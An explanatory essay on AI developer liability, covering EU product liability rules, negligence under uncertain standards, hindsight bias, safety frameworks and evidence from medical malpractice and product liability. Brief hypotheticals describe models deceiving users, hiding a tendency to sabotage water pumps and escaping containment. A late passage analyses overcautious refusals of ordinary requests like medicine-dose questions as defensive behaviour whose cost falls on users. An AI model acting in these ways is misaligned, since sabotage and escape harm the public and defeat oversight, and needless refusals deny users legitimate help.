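The European Union has reached a different compromise in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which will govern products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive expressly counts software as a product, a question that American courts have left open. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

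Manufacturers can avoid liability under the development-risk defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, explains that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew.

Both the defence and the argument about what it means when experts disagree are older than the directive. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Commission complained that British law made it too easy for manufacturers to escape liability by asking what a producer of similar goods might be expected to discover. The court rejected the complaint but agreed that industry practice does not determine the state of knowledge. Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, went further.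 He thought a manufacturer could no longer call a danger unforeseeable once a single researcher had published a warning that the manufacturer could reasonably have found, even if most scientists disagreed.

If Tesauro's reading were applied to AI, much would depend on how a court described the defect. Researchers have published warnings about nearly every kind of catastrophe, so the defence would be nearly useless if the court described the defect in general terms, such as the possibility that advanced models deceive their users. The defence would be quite generous if the court insisted on specifics, because a developer might be able to prove that no existing method could have found, for example, one particular model's hidden tendency to sabotage water pumps.

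Developers also have to keep learning after release. The directive covers knowledge available for as long as a product remains within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs its model on its own servers can't rely on what was known at launch if scientists discover the defect six months later.

The rules also make proof easier for victims. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim only has to show that the defect or the causal link was likely, and the manufacturer must then rebut the presumption. The Council mentions claims that would require explaining how an AI system works internally. Countries may also withhold the development-risk defence for specific kinds of products if the public interest justifies it, and those that already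 withheld it may continue to.

Still, the directive would not cover much of the damage in a catastrophe. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The hospital whose machines an escaped worm disabled would get nothing, though its injured patients might be compensated. The developer could also argue that it never placed the experimental model on the market.

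The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Parliament was divided over reviving it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a law that also covered testing and development, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right thought the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough. Reviving the old proposal might not satisfy critics. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's original pair of proposals half-hearted because they relied mainly on disclosure of evidence and narrow presumptions. He wanted truly strict liability for some high-risk systems, and for general-purpose models only in specific high-risk uses.

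### What a vague standard does to spending on safety

A developer reading all these cases would learn that it must be reasonable, but not how much to spend. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) explains how companies respond to this kind of uncertainty. The mathematics appeared a year earlier in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985).

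Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of harm, L the loss, and F(x) the chance that a court would find x insufficient. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)L. The company minimises

x + F(x)p(x)L.

Uncertainty gives the company reasons to take both less care and more. The company may escape liability even if it was careless, so it counts only part of the harm that care prevents. But extra care also makes a court less likely to hold it liable for whatever harm remains, which benefits the company but not the victims.

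At the level of care that is best for society, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm. The company saves only F(x) of that dollar, a shortfall of 1 − F(x). But spending the dollar also lowers the chance of blame, which saves the company another −F′(x)p(x)L, where F′(x) is the (negative) change in the chance of blame per extra dollar. The company will spend too little if the shortfall is larger than this second saving, and too much if it is smaller.

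The table gives an example of each. In both, a developer that could pay for a $10 billion harm can spend $4 million, $10 million or $16 million on care. Courts are equally unpredictable in the two examples, and spending $10 million is best for society in each.

| Kind of risk | Spending on care | Chance a court finds it insufficient | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost |
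|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to reduce | $4m | 70% | $70m | $74m | $53m |
| Hard to reduce | $10m | 50% | $60m | $70m | $40m |
| Hard to reduce | $16m | 30% | $58m | $74m | $33.4m |
| Easy to reduce | $4m | 70% | $8m | $12m | $9.6m |
| Easy to reduce | $10m | 50% | $1m | $11m | $10.5m |
| Easy to reduce | $16m | 30% | $0.5m | $16.5m | $16.2m |

When the risk is hard to reduce, the developer spends $16 million. The last $6 million prevents only $2 million of expected harm, but it cuts the chance of blame for a large remaining danger from 50% to 30%. This spending is defensive, even though it goes on real safety measures. When the risk is easy to reduce, the developer spends only $4 million. It forgoes another $6 million of precautions that would prevent $7 million of expected harm, because it might escape paying for that harm anyway. Calfee and Craswell likewise concluded that companies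 are most likely to take too little care when the ideal precautions would remove nearly all of the risk.

Courts sometimes need to lower damages rather than raise them. A traditional recommendation is to divide damages by the chance of being held liable, which would double them if that chance is 50%. In the easy case, raising damages by a fifth would be enough to make the developer spend $10 million. In the hard case, the court would have to cut damages by more than half.

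Courts might eliminate the problem of excessive care by being stricter about causation. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) describes this objection, which the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady raised. Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose a ten-foot fence is ideal but a court mistakenly demands eleven feet. If the owner must pay only for injuries from balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, he has no reason to add the extra foot, because it costs more than the injuries it prevents. In the hard case above, raising spending from $10 million to $16 million would have prevented only one catastrophe in thirty. A developer liable for just those catastrophes would stop at $10 million.

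Schwartz found Kahan and Grady's account persuasive in principle, but thought courts often ignore the question when it is hard to answer. With AI, the answer will sometimes be easy to find. If a criminal got dangerous instructions from a model and the developer kept the logs, an expert could run the same requests through the filter the developer lacked and see whether it blocked them. But nobody could test in a similar way whether three more months of testing would have uncovered a hidden flaw.

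Schwartz expected excessive care to be the more common result unless decision-makers' views of reasonable care varied greatly. Views about AI catastrophes do vary greatly. If a developer can't predict whether a jury will side with the pessimist or the optimist, spending another $6 million may hardly change its chance of being blamed, and it would then have less reason to take excessive care.

Limited assets weaken that motive further. If the developer in the hard case had only $1 billion to lose, it would spend $4 million, because its expected cost would be $8.9 million if it spent that much and $13 million if it spent the ideal amount. A vague standard is therefore more likely to produce too little care against the largest and most disputed catastrophes, and too much against smaller harms that a developer expects to pay for. This is only a theoretical prediction. Schwartz found almost no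 evidence on how often courts make mistakes or how companies respond to them.

Companies also dislike uncertainty itself. Calfee and Craswell showed that a risk-averse company will take more care than their basic model predicts. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain why large corporations may accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Developers may want a safe harbour for the same reason, even if its conditions are demanding.

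### Judging the decision after the disaster

A jury considers the developer's decision only after something has gone wrong. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how much this matters. They asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge during the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

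All the students watched slides and heard nearly the same testimony from six witnesses, which lasted about half an hour. Some acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Only 24% of the planners wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors found the city negligent for not hiring one.

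The judge also warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. Of these jurors, 56% found the city negligent, almost the same as the 58% of those who heard no warning. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors. Leaving the decision to a judge may not help much, since Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes the same bias in judges.

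The experiment was small, and its jurors were students who decided alone. They received no instruction on the burden of proof, and such an instruction might have helped the city. The experiment also didn't test anything like a disputed one-in-a-million risk. Hindsight may inflate estimates of such a risk even more, because there is no record of past events, like the record of floods, to limit them.

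Jurors can sometimes use hindsight correctly. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what an outcome reveals about the earlier risk. Suppose the two experts put the chance of catastrophe itself at 0.1% and 0.001%, and a developer has good reason to give the pessimist only a 10% chance of being right. The $40 million precaution then has an expected benefit of about $11 million, so the developer reasonably declines it. If the catastrophe happens, the probability that the pessimist was right rises from 10% to 92%. Jurors would be correct to conclude that the pessimist had probably been right, but wrong to blame the developer for not knowing it beforehand.

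Kamin and Rachlinski expected hindsight bias to make companies spend too much on safety. This follows if jurors still give companies credit for extra care. If jurors blame a company no matter how careful it was, extra care does not protect it from liability, and negligence becomes strict liability in practice. A company that could pay the damages in full would then take the right amount of care.

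If juries blame companies that took reasonable care, negligence law loses its main benefit for a company that couldn't pay the damages. The $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example would adopt the advanced safety regime only if it thought the chance of a jury blaming it anyway was below 40%. In the drawbridge experiment, 57% of jurors condemned a decision that 76% of planners had supported. If developers expect real juries to behave like this, the prospect of being protected by reasonable care may not change what they do.

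### Published safety frameworks as evidence of care

New laws require developers to produce documents that could make the standard of care less vague. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Catastrophic risks are those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives victims no new right to sue.

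New York's RAISE Act has moved closer to the Californian approach. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have written something like a standard of care into the statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating amendments that dropped this ban and kept the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027.

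Although neither law makes developers liable to victims, lawyers could use the frameworks in an ordinary negligence case. If most developers promise to test for a certain capability before release, a plaintiff can present those promises as evidence of custom. A developer that lists a danger in its framework would have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. And because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, breaking a promise in it may also violate the statute. California law presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a law and causes the kind of harm the law was intended to prevent, to the kind of person it was intended to protect. Defendants would no doubt argue that SB 53 is only about transparency.

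Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that even voluntary standards have legal force. They cite the tugboat case to show that courts look for reasonable practice as well as common practice, which could give weight to the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. They also think thorough documentation makes everyone better off, because it lets outsiders check a developer's safety claims and lowers the liability of developers that behave responsibly.

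But documents can lower liability without lowering the risk. The developer that spends $10 million on a hard-to-reduce risk could spend another $1 million on paperwork. If that cut its chance of being blamed from 50% to 45%, it would save $3 million in expected damages without making the public any safer. If the risk were easy to reduce, the same paperwork would save only $50,000. Paperwork therefore saves the most when a lot of danger remains, provided it impresses jurors. It may not, since jurors sometimes punish a company for analysing a risk and then accepting it.

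A company can also increase its legal risk by making specific commitments in its framework. Suppose one developer pledges to halt a release if its model escapes containment in more than one test out of a thousand, and another pledges to "consider appropriate mitigations". The specific pledge is better for safety because outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. But it is also much easier to break, and a plaintiff would use the breach against the company, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vague one.

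Kierans and colleagues recognise the danger of superficial compliance. They cite research showing that formal procedures in Japan's nuclear industry had allowed people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They want developers to record what they chose to give up for safety or speed, and why.

European guidance tries to back the documents with people and resources. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must name who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each kind of risk, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A plaintiff's lawyer could then ask whether the executive in charge of containment had enough engineers, which is a better question than whether the company had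 a containment policy.

Courts can likewise look beyond the documents. A framework reduces expected harm if it changes what the company does, for instance by stopping a release after a failed test. A developer that had delayed a model under its own rules would have far better evidence of care than one whose framework had never stopped anything. Such evidence is expensive to fake because the developer loses revenue during the delay.

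## Did malpractice liability make medicine safer or only costlier?

In theory, a vague standard of care can produce either too little care or too much, so we need evidence to tell which is more common. Medicine has a lot of it, because American patients have sued doctors for malpractice (negligence by a health professional) in large numbers for decades. States have also changed their liability rules at different times, so researchers can compare how doctors behave under stronger and weaker liability. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31% of American doctors have been sued for malpractice. More than 70% of those suits ended without a payment to the patient.

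Defensive medicine is care that departs from sound practice mainly because the doctor fears a lawsuit. Researchers call one form assurance behaviour, in which doctors order extra tests, referrals or treatments so that nobody can accuse them of missing something. A surgeon might order a scan that she thinks is pointless, for example. The other form is avoidance behaviour, in which doctors avoid patients or procedures that seem likely to lead to a lawsuit. A surgeon might turn down a frail patient who needs a risky operation.

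A test that a doctor orders for fear of a lawsuit can still protect the patient, so researchers have to find out both whether liability changes what doctors do and whether patients benefit.

### What doctors report about themselves

In 2003, David Studdert and colleagues conducted the best-known survey of defensive medicine. They sent questionnaires to Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine, and 824 replied, as Chan describes in *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*. According to Fox News' *Doctors Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care*, 93% of respondents reported practising defensive medicine, and 92% reported ordering extra tests, procedures or referrals.

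These percentages show how many doctors practise defensive medicine, but not how much. A doctor who orders one needless scan a month counts the same as a doctor who orders ten a day, so we can't work out the cost of defensive medicine from the survey.

The place and time were also unusual. According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, Studdert chose Pennsylvania because malpractice claims and rising premiums had hit it especially hard. Several insurers had just left the state, and the rest had raised their prices steeply. Sage and Underhill (2020) recall in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that medical societies warned during such crises that doctors would leave unless states restricted lawsuits. Doctors in the middle of that campaign had a reason to describe the problem as severe.

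Doctors may not know their own motives. A doctor can order a scan because she fears a lawsuit, the patient is anxious, her colleagues all do it, or she earns money from it, and often for several reasons at once. The researcher Emily Carrier said in Schneider's *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps* that "there are many reasons why someone might order a test."

*Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* (2026) reports much lower figures from a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced claims. Of these, 36% were ordering more tests, 22% were avoiding certain patients and 20% were avoiding certain procedures. Unlike many of the doctors in Pennsylvania, all of them had faced a claim, but they were reporting how they had changed their practice, a narrower question than whether they ever practise defensively.

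Extra spending may well protect doctors from lawsuits. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that doctors who spent more faced fewer malpractice claims in six of seven specialties, according to Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?*. Internists in the lowest fifth for spending spent about $19,000 per hospital admission and had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following year, while those in the top fifth spent about $39,000 and had a 0.3% chance.

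If all of that difference were defensive, a doctor who admitted 100 patients a year would be spending an extra $2 million a year to lower the chance of a claim by 1.2 percentage points. That is about $167 million for each claim avoided. Doctors wouldn't spend their own money this way, but patients and their insurers pay for the care. The doctors who spent more may also have injured fewer patients, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra care was useless.

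### How much does the fear of lawsuits add to spending?

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) looked for defensive medicine in spending and patient outcomes instead of asking doctors about their motives. They studied all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. State reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, lowered medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications. If doctors can drop that much care without hurting patients, much of that care was probably defensive.

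The Congressional Budget Office later cast doubt on the size of this effect, as Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2017) recount in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*. The office first found a similar 5.2% fall in Medicare's hospital spending. But Medicare had started paying hospitals in a new way in 1984, and when the office accounted for earlier hospital prices, the fall shrank to 1.6%, too small to distinguish from chance. Kessler and McClellan may have credited tort reform with savings that came partly from the new payment system.

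The American military provides a cleaner test, because active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base can't sue the doctors or the government for malpractice. Their dependants can sue, and so can active-duty patients who go to a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how doctors behave without the threat of a lawsuit.

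Hospitals on and off base differ in ways other than immunity from lawsuits, so Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients, who cannot sue over care on base, with dependants, who can sue in both places. Suppose care for active-duty patients costs $9,500 on base and $10,300 off base, while care for dependants costs $10,000 on base and $10,300 off base. Then $300 of the $800 difference for active-duty patients comes from the hospitals themselves, and the remaining $500, about 5%, is the effect of immunity. Frakes and Gruber also looked at what happened when hospitals on bases closed and active-duty patients moved to places where they could sue.

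NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) covers nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. It found, using two methods, that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who could not sue, and there was no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital.

Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they have less to gain from ordering tests, and active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Frakes and Gruber call their result "suggestive evidence", and the least certain part is their finding that patients were not harmed. Suppose an average admission costs $20,000, so that liability adds $1,000, and saving a life is worth $10 million. The extra care would be worth its cost if it saved one patient in 10,000. Even with half a million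 patients in each of two groups and a 0.2% death rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. A study can therefore miss a benefit large enough to justify the cost. However, Frakes and Gruber also found no increase in readmissions, which are much more common than deaths.

*National Costs Of The Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimates the national cost of medical liability at $55.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or 2.4% of health spending. Defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion of this, or about 2% of health spending, according to KFF Health News' *Study*. Nobody can observe the national total directly, so any such estimate has to extrapolate from studies of particular patients and has the same uncertainties. But the estimate for defensive medicine is far below the figures politicians have used. *The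 Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (Frakes, 2015) mentions a Republican congressman's suggestion that defensive medicine could account for as much as 26% of health spending, or $650 billion.

### When weaker liability led to more treatment

Moghtaderi and colleagues found that doctors tested more after states capped malpractice damages, the opposite of what we would expect if they overtest because they fear lawsuits. From 2002 to 2005, nine states capped damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. The study compared them with 20 states that had no caps, using records on about 2 million Medicare patients a year from 1999 to 2011.

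After the caps, doctors ordered more cardiac stress tests and, in most versions of the analysis, more CT and MRI scans. Most of the increases were around 4% to 6%. Spending on laboratory tests and radiology rose by 4% to 5%. Invasive heart procedures did not increase and probably fell by a similar percentage. The caps had no detectable effect on mortality.

The researchers' explanation is that doctors became more willing to accept uncertainty. A doctor who suspects heart disease can start with a stress test or thread a catheter into the heart, which is more precise but riskier for the patient. In a companion study of the same reforms, the researchers found that doctors used the catheter less often as a first test and were much less likely to use it after a stress test. The total number of patients they checked for heart disease did not change. Some of the extra stress tests therefore replaced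 catheter tests that doctors had been using partly to protect themselves.

Childbirth shows even more clearly why liability can either increase or reduce treatment. Obstetricians have long said that they perform caesareans to avoid lawsuits over injured babies, but a mother can also sue if an unnecessary caesarean injures her. Weaker liability reduces both threats, so it could lead to fewer caesareans or to more, depending on which threat mattered more to doctors.

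According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found in 2008 that caps on non-economic damages led to more caesareans and more complications, but that complications fell when states reformed joint and several liability. That rule lets a patient collect the full award from any one of several defendants, so a hospital might pay for an injury that was mostly the doctor's fault. Making each defendant pay only its own share could therefore give the doctor more reason to be careful, even though people usually describe this reform as a reduction in liability.

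The military data show the same pattern for caesareans. In a second study, published in 2020, Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from lawsuits led to slightly more caesareans, with no detectable effect on the health outcomes they measured. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been preventing some operations. But Jena's team found that obstetricians who performed relatively more caesareans faced fewer claims, so an individual doctor may still have been right to think that operating was legally safer.

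Other studies of childbirth reached different results. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) argues that Currie and MacLeod's estimates are less reliable because few states changed their caps during the period they studied. Two later studies found that caps reduced caesareans in pregnancies not considered high-risk, where the operation is more likely to be unnecessary. Across all the research on intensive procedures in childbirth, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that tort reform reduced them, ten that it increased them and thirty that it made no detectable difference.

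Courtemanche and Garuccio see a clearer pattern outside childbirth and testing. In most of the better-designed studies, caps on damages reduced the use of treatments such as heart procedures and antibiotic prescriptions. The studies found no consistent change in patients' health, which Courtemanche and Garuccio take as a sign that some of the earlier treatment was defensive. They warn, however, that a finding of no effect may mean a study was too imprecise to detect one. The review, which a hospital association paid for, also leaves out what victims lose when a cap reduces their compensation.

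Avoidance is harder to observe, since a patient whom a surgeon turns away may leave no record. Researchers have instead counted the doctors practising in each state. Several studies found that caps on damages increased the number, while others found no change. One study found an increase in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but none in low-risk specialties, as one would expect if liability had been keeping doctors away. Another found no effect overall but an increase in rural areas, where doctors are often scarce. If liability drives the only obstetrician out of a rural county, no hospital will count the resulting harm to patients as a medical error.

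### Does liability prevent injuries?

Studies of spending can show that liability is expensive, but they are little help in judging safety unless they also measure injuries well. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examined adverse events in hospital that good care can often prevent. It compared five states that capped non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, according to the legal scholarship review site Jotwell) with states that did not. Preventable adverse events became more common after the caps.

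This is some of the best evidence that malpractice liability makes patients safer, but it is limited. In an early abstract posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, Zabinski and Black reported that patient safety "generally falls" after the reforms, but their published finding concerns only certain non-fatal injuries, and they found no increase in deaths. Five states is also a small number, and something else might have happened there at about the same time.

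Frakes and Jena studied many more reforms, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and surveys of cancer screening from 1987 to 2008. They found that damage caps had almost no effect on the quality of care. They could not rule out a small decline in quality, but an increase of more than about 7% in deaths, avoidable admissions or childbirth injuries was unlikely.

They then examined a different kind of reform. Many states used to judge doctors by the customs of their own area, so a doctor in an area with poor care could meet the legal standard by providing equally poor care. About 14 states switched to a national standard during the study period. The switch raised what courts required where care had been worse than average, and arguably lowered it where care had been better.

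The table shows the estimated change in four kinds of harm. A negative number means care improved. The adjusted estimates account for differences between states and their existing trends.

| Harm | After a damage cap | National standard, states with worse care | The same, adjusted | National standard, states with better care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | −9.0% | +5.2% |
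| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | −47.4% | −22.3% | −1.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −28.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | −40.3% | −42.0% | +11% |

Care improved substantially where the legal standard rose and did not deteriorate much where it fell. To explain this, Frakes and Jena argue that earlier researchers discussed liability "pressure" without asking what it pushed doctors to do. If the law requires only what doctors already do, a cap on damages lowers the penalty for falling below a standard that most doctors meet anyway, whereas a higher standard requires them to change how they practice.

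The sizes of the estimated effects are less reliable than the general pattern, because adjustment halves the fall in avoidable admissions and more than doubles the fall in childbirth injuries. States with unusually bad results also tend to improve even without a change in the law, because bad luck seldom lasts. Frakes and Jena checked for this and found that the states with worse care had not been catching up before the law changed. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) conclude more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the law requires better care.

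Most studies have not found that malpractice liability improves the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 of them. Outside obstetrics, 15 of 20 studies found no link between liability and deaths, and none of seven found a link with readmissions or avoidable admissions. Links were somewhat more common for measures closer to the care itself. Seven of 16 obstetric studies found limited evidence of a link, as did five of 12 studies of other outcomes, such as adverse events and patient satisfaction.

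Sage and Underhill find the review convincing overall but explain why it may understate deterrence. In 21 of the 37 studies, the researchers measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which rise when doctors are careless. Suppose careless doctors in one region would injure 110 of every 10,000 patients, but frequent lawsuits prevent a tenth of these injuries, leaving 99. In another region, patients seldom sue, but more careful doctors injure 100 of every 10,000. A researcher comparing the regions would find almost the same injury rate and might conclude that lawsuits don't prevent injuries, even though they prevented 11 per 10,000 patients in the first region.

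Doctors also get a weak signal from the legal system. Many patients injured by negligence never sue, while some sue over good care. Sage and Underhill add that doctors often don't know the law in their own state and get their beliefs about it from anecdotes, insurance premiums and political campaigns. Doctors who don't know that their state has capped damages can't respond to the cap.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

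Some of the disagreement comes from how much liability each reform removed. Non-economic damages make up over half of a typical malpractice award, so a cap can reduce awards considerably. But insurers usually pay the award, and the doctor still faces the stress, lost time and damage to reputation that come with a lawsuit. Immunity removes all of this, so one would expect a larger effect in the military than in a state with a new cap.

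That can't be the whole explanation. Georgia, South Carolina and Texas made it much harder to prove malpractice against emergency doctors, which should have brought those doctors closer to immunity than a cap on damages does. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that researchers found no effect on diagnostic testing in these states, and a drop in charges per visit only in Georgia. Perhaps the doctors didn't trust the new laws to protect them, or they were ordering tests for other reasons.

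How doctors are paid also affects how they respond to liability, though researchers disagree about the direction. Frakes argues that doctors who earn more by doing more already provide so much care that liability adds little. In his data, damage caps had a larger effect where more people belonged to health maintenance organisations, insurers that try to limit unnecessary care. But *Medical Liability, Managed Care, and Defensive Medicine* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) found that caps saved less in areas with a lot of managed care, at least among patients with milder heart disease, because managed care had already cut some of the defensive treatment. Both effects may exist, and their balance may depend on the treatment and on how strictly the insurer limits it.

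Results also differ because researchers measured different things. A study of total spending can miss a rise in stress tests that accompanies a fall in heart surgery, and a study of death rates can miss an increase in injuries that patients survive. Zabinski and Black's finding that caps led to more non-fatal injuries is therefore consistent with the many studies that found no change in deaths.

Taken together, the studies indicate that malpractice liability has made some care costlier without detectable benefit, and the military result of about 5% is a reasonable estimate for hospital inpatients. Liability has probably also prevented some non-fatal injuries. There is little evidence that the threat of larger awards alone makes doctors much safer. The largest improvements followed changes in what the law required of doctors whose care had been poor, although this evidence comes from only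 about 14 states.

The budget office predicted in 2009 that a national package of tort reforms would reduce medical costs from defensive practice by only 0.3%. But the package would have left the standard of care and most of the experience of a lawsuit unchanged, so, as Frakes points out, such small effects don't show that doctors ignore the law.

### What carries over to AI developers

Medical injuries are common enough to measure. In Frakes and Jena's records, nearly 4% of deliveries seriously injured the mother, so a hospital with 3,000 deliveries a year would expect almost 120 such injuries and could soon tell whether a new procedure was helping. A developer can learn from chatbot injuries in the same way, but neither developers nor courts can do this with catastrophes that have never happened. This makes defensive behaviour more likely, because a developer can keep a measure that only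 looks careful for years without anyone discovering that it doesn't work. The threat of liability may also be weaker for developers, since most doctors know a colleague whom a patient has sued, while no developer has yet faced a lawsuit over a catastrophe. Developers may therefore take fewer precautions out of fear than doctors do, but waste a larger share of the money they spend on them.

Because a doctor's insurer pays the damages, the doctor mainly wants to avoid the ordeal of a lawsuit, which can follow good care as well as bad. An AI developer would have to pay most of a very large award itself, so it gains directly from preventing the injuries that lead to awards. It should therefore be less inclined than an insured doctor to take measures that only discourage lawsuits, at least for harms whose damages it can afford.

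An AI developer is an organisation, so it resembles a hospital more than a doctor. Sage and Underhill expect liability to work better when it falls on organisations, because most serious medical errors have organisational causes and a hospital can change its procedures. A company can also pay lawyers to follow changes in the law, whereas doctors rely partly on rumour. So the weak response of individual doctors to damage caps doesn't show that a large developer would respond weakly to a similar change.

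Following settled custom usually protects doctors from liability, despite *Helling v. Carey*, so their main worry is that a court will misunderstand the custom. Developers have no comparable custom for how long to test a frontier model or when to delay its release. For harms they expect to pay for, this lack of custom makes defensive behaviour more likely, since extra care may protect them from liability even when the added safety no longer justifies the expense. But it also gives courts and legislators more room to improve matters. If developers respond as doctors did to national standards, a clear requirement to test for a particular danger could change the least careful companies' behaviour far more than a larger damages award would.

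The last difference is who pays for the precautions. When a doctor orders an unnecessary scan, the patient or an insurer pays for it, and many doctors earn a fee. A salaried military doctor earns no extra fee but doesn't pay for the scan either. A developer pays its own testers and loses revenue if it delays a release, so it is less likely than a doctor to overdo testing for legal protection.

Developers are more likely to act defensively by making models refuse requests than by testing needlessly. Users bear much of the burden of these refusals, as when a model won't answer questions about medicine doses. Refusing such requests is like a surgeon turning away a frail patient, but a doctor usually makes that choice one patient at a time, while a developer can make it for millions of users by changing how it trains a model.

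## Did product liability make new technologies safer or keep them off the market?

A doctor who fears lawsuits usually chooses among existing treatments, but a manufacturer can invent a safer product. Liability encourages this because a safer product costs its maker less in damages. But damages also make products less profitable, so the maker may withdraw a product or never develop it.

Liability can make a product safer or drive it off the market, depending on how profitable the product is and how much safer engineers can make it. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year before damages and causes $6 million of harm, all of which the maker must pay for. If a $2 million redesign would cut the harm to $1 million, the maker will choose it, because its profit rises from $4 million to $7 million. But if the product causes $15 million of harm and the redesign would cut this only to $12 million,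 the maker loses money with either design, so it leaves the market. The outcome also depends on the courts, because a redesign does little to help a company if people sue it over injuries that its product didn't cause.

### Research spending and patents

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found signs that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation. They compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure each company's exposure. Higher liability costs went with more product innovation where those costs were low to moderate, but with less where they were very high. They estimated that, at the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which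 would make sense if companies were trying to avoid claims about defective designs. But inventive companies may also attract more lawsuits because new products have unfamiliar dangers, so the comparison can't prove that liability caused the research.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) provides better evidence of causation because it studies changes in state law between 1985 and 2005. When states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, patenting of medical instruments in those states fell by about 14%. The fall was largest in fields where patients sue most often, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments didn't fall, so a general slump in those states probably doesn't explain the result.

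The caps mainly protected doctors, so they probably affected inventors by lowering demand. Doctors who feared lawsuits had been buying instruments that made accidents less likely, and they bought fewer once the caps reduced that threat. Some of the lost inventions may have had little value, since doctors in Galasso and Luo's model sometimes adopt a low-risk device for legal protection even though it does little for patients. The caps also had no detectable effect on the most valuable patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

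Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves have a more mixed effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit over one type of device, its yearly chance of seeking approval for a new device of that type was about 40% lower, at about 22% instead of 37%. Such litigation lasts about seven years on average, so a company loses roughly one year in which it would have introduced something new. Competitors selling the same type of device also slowed, by about half as much.

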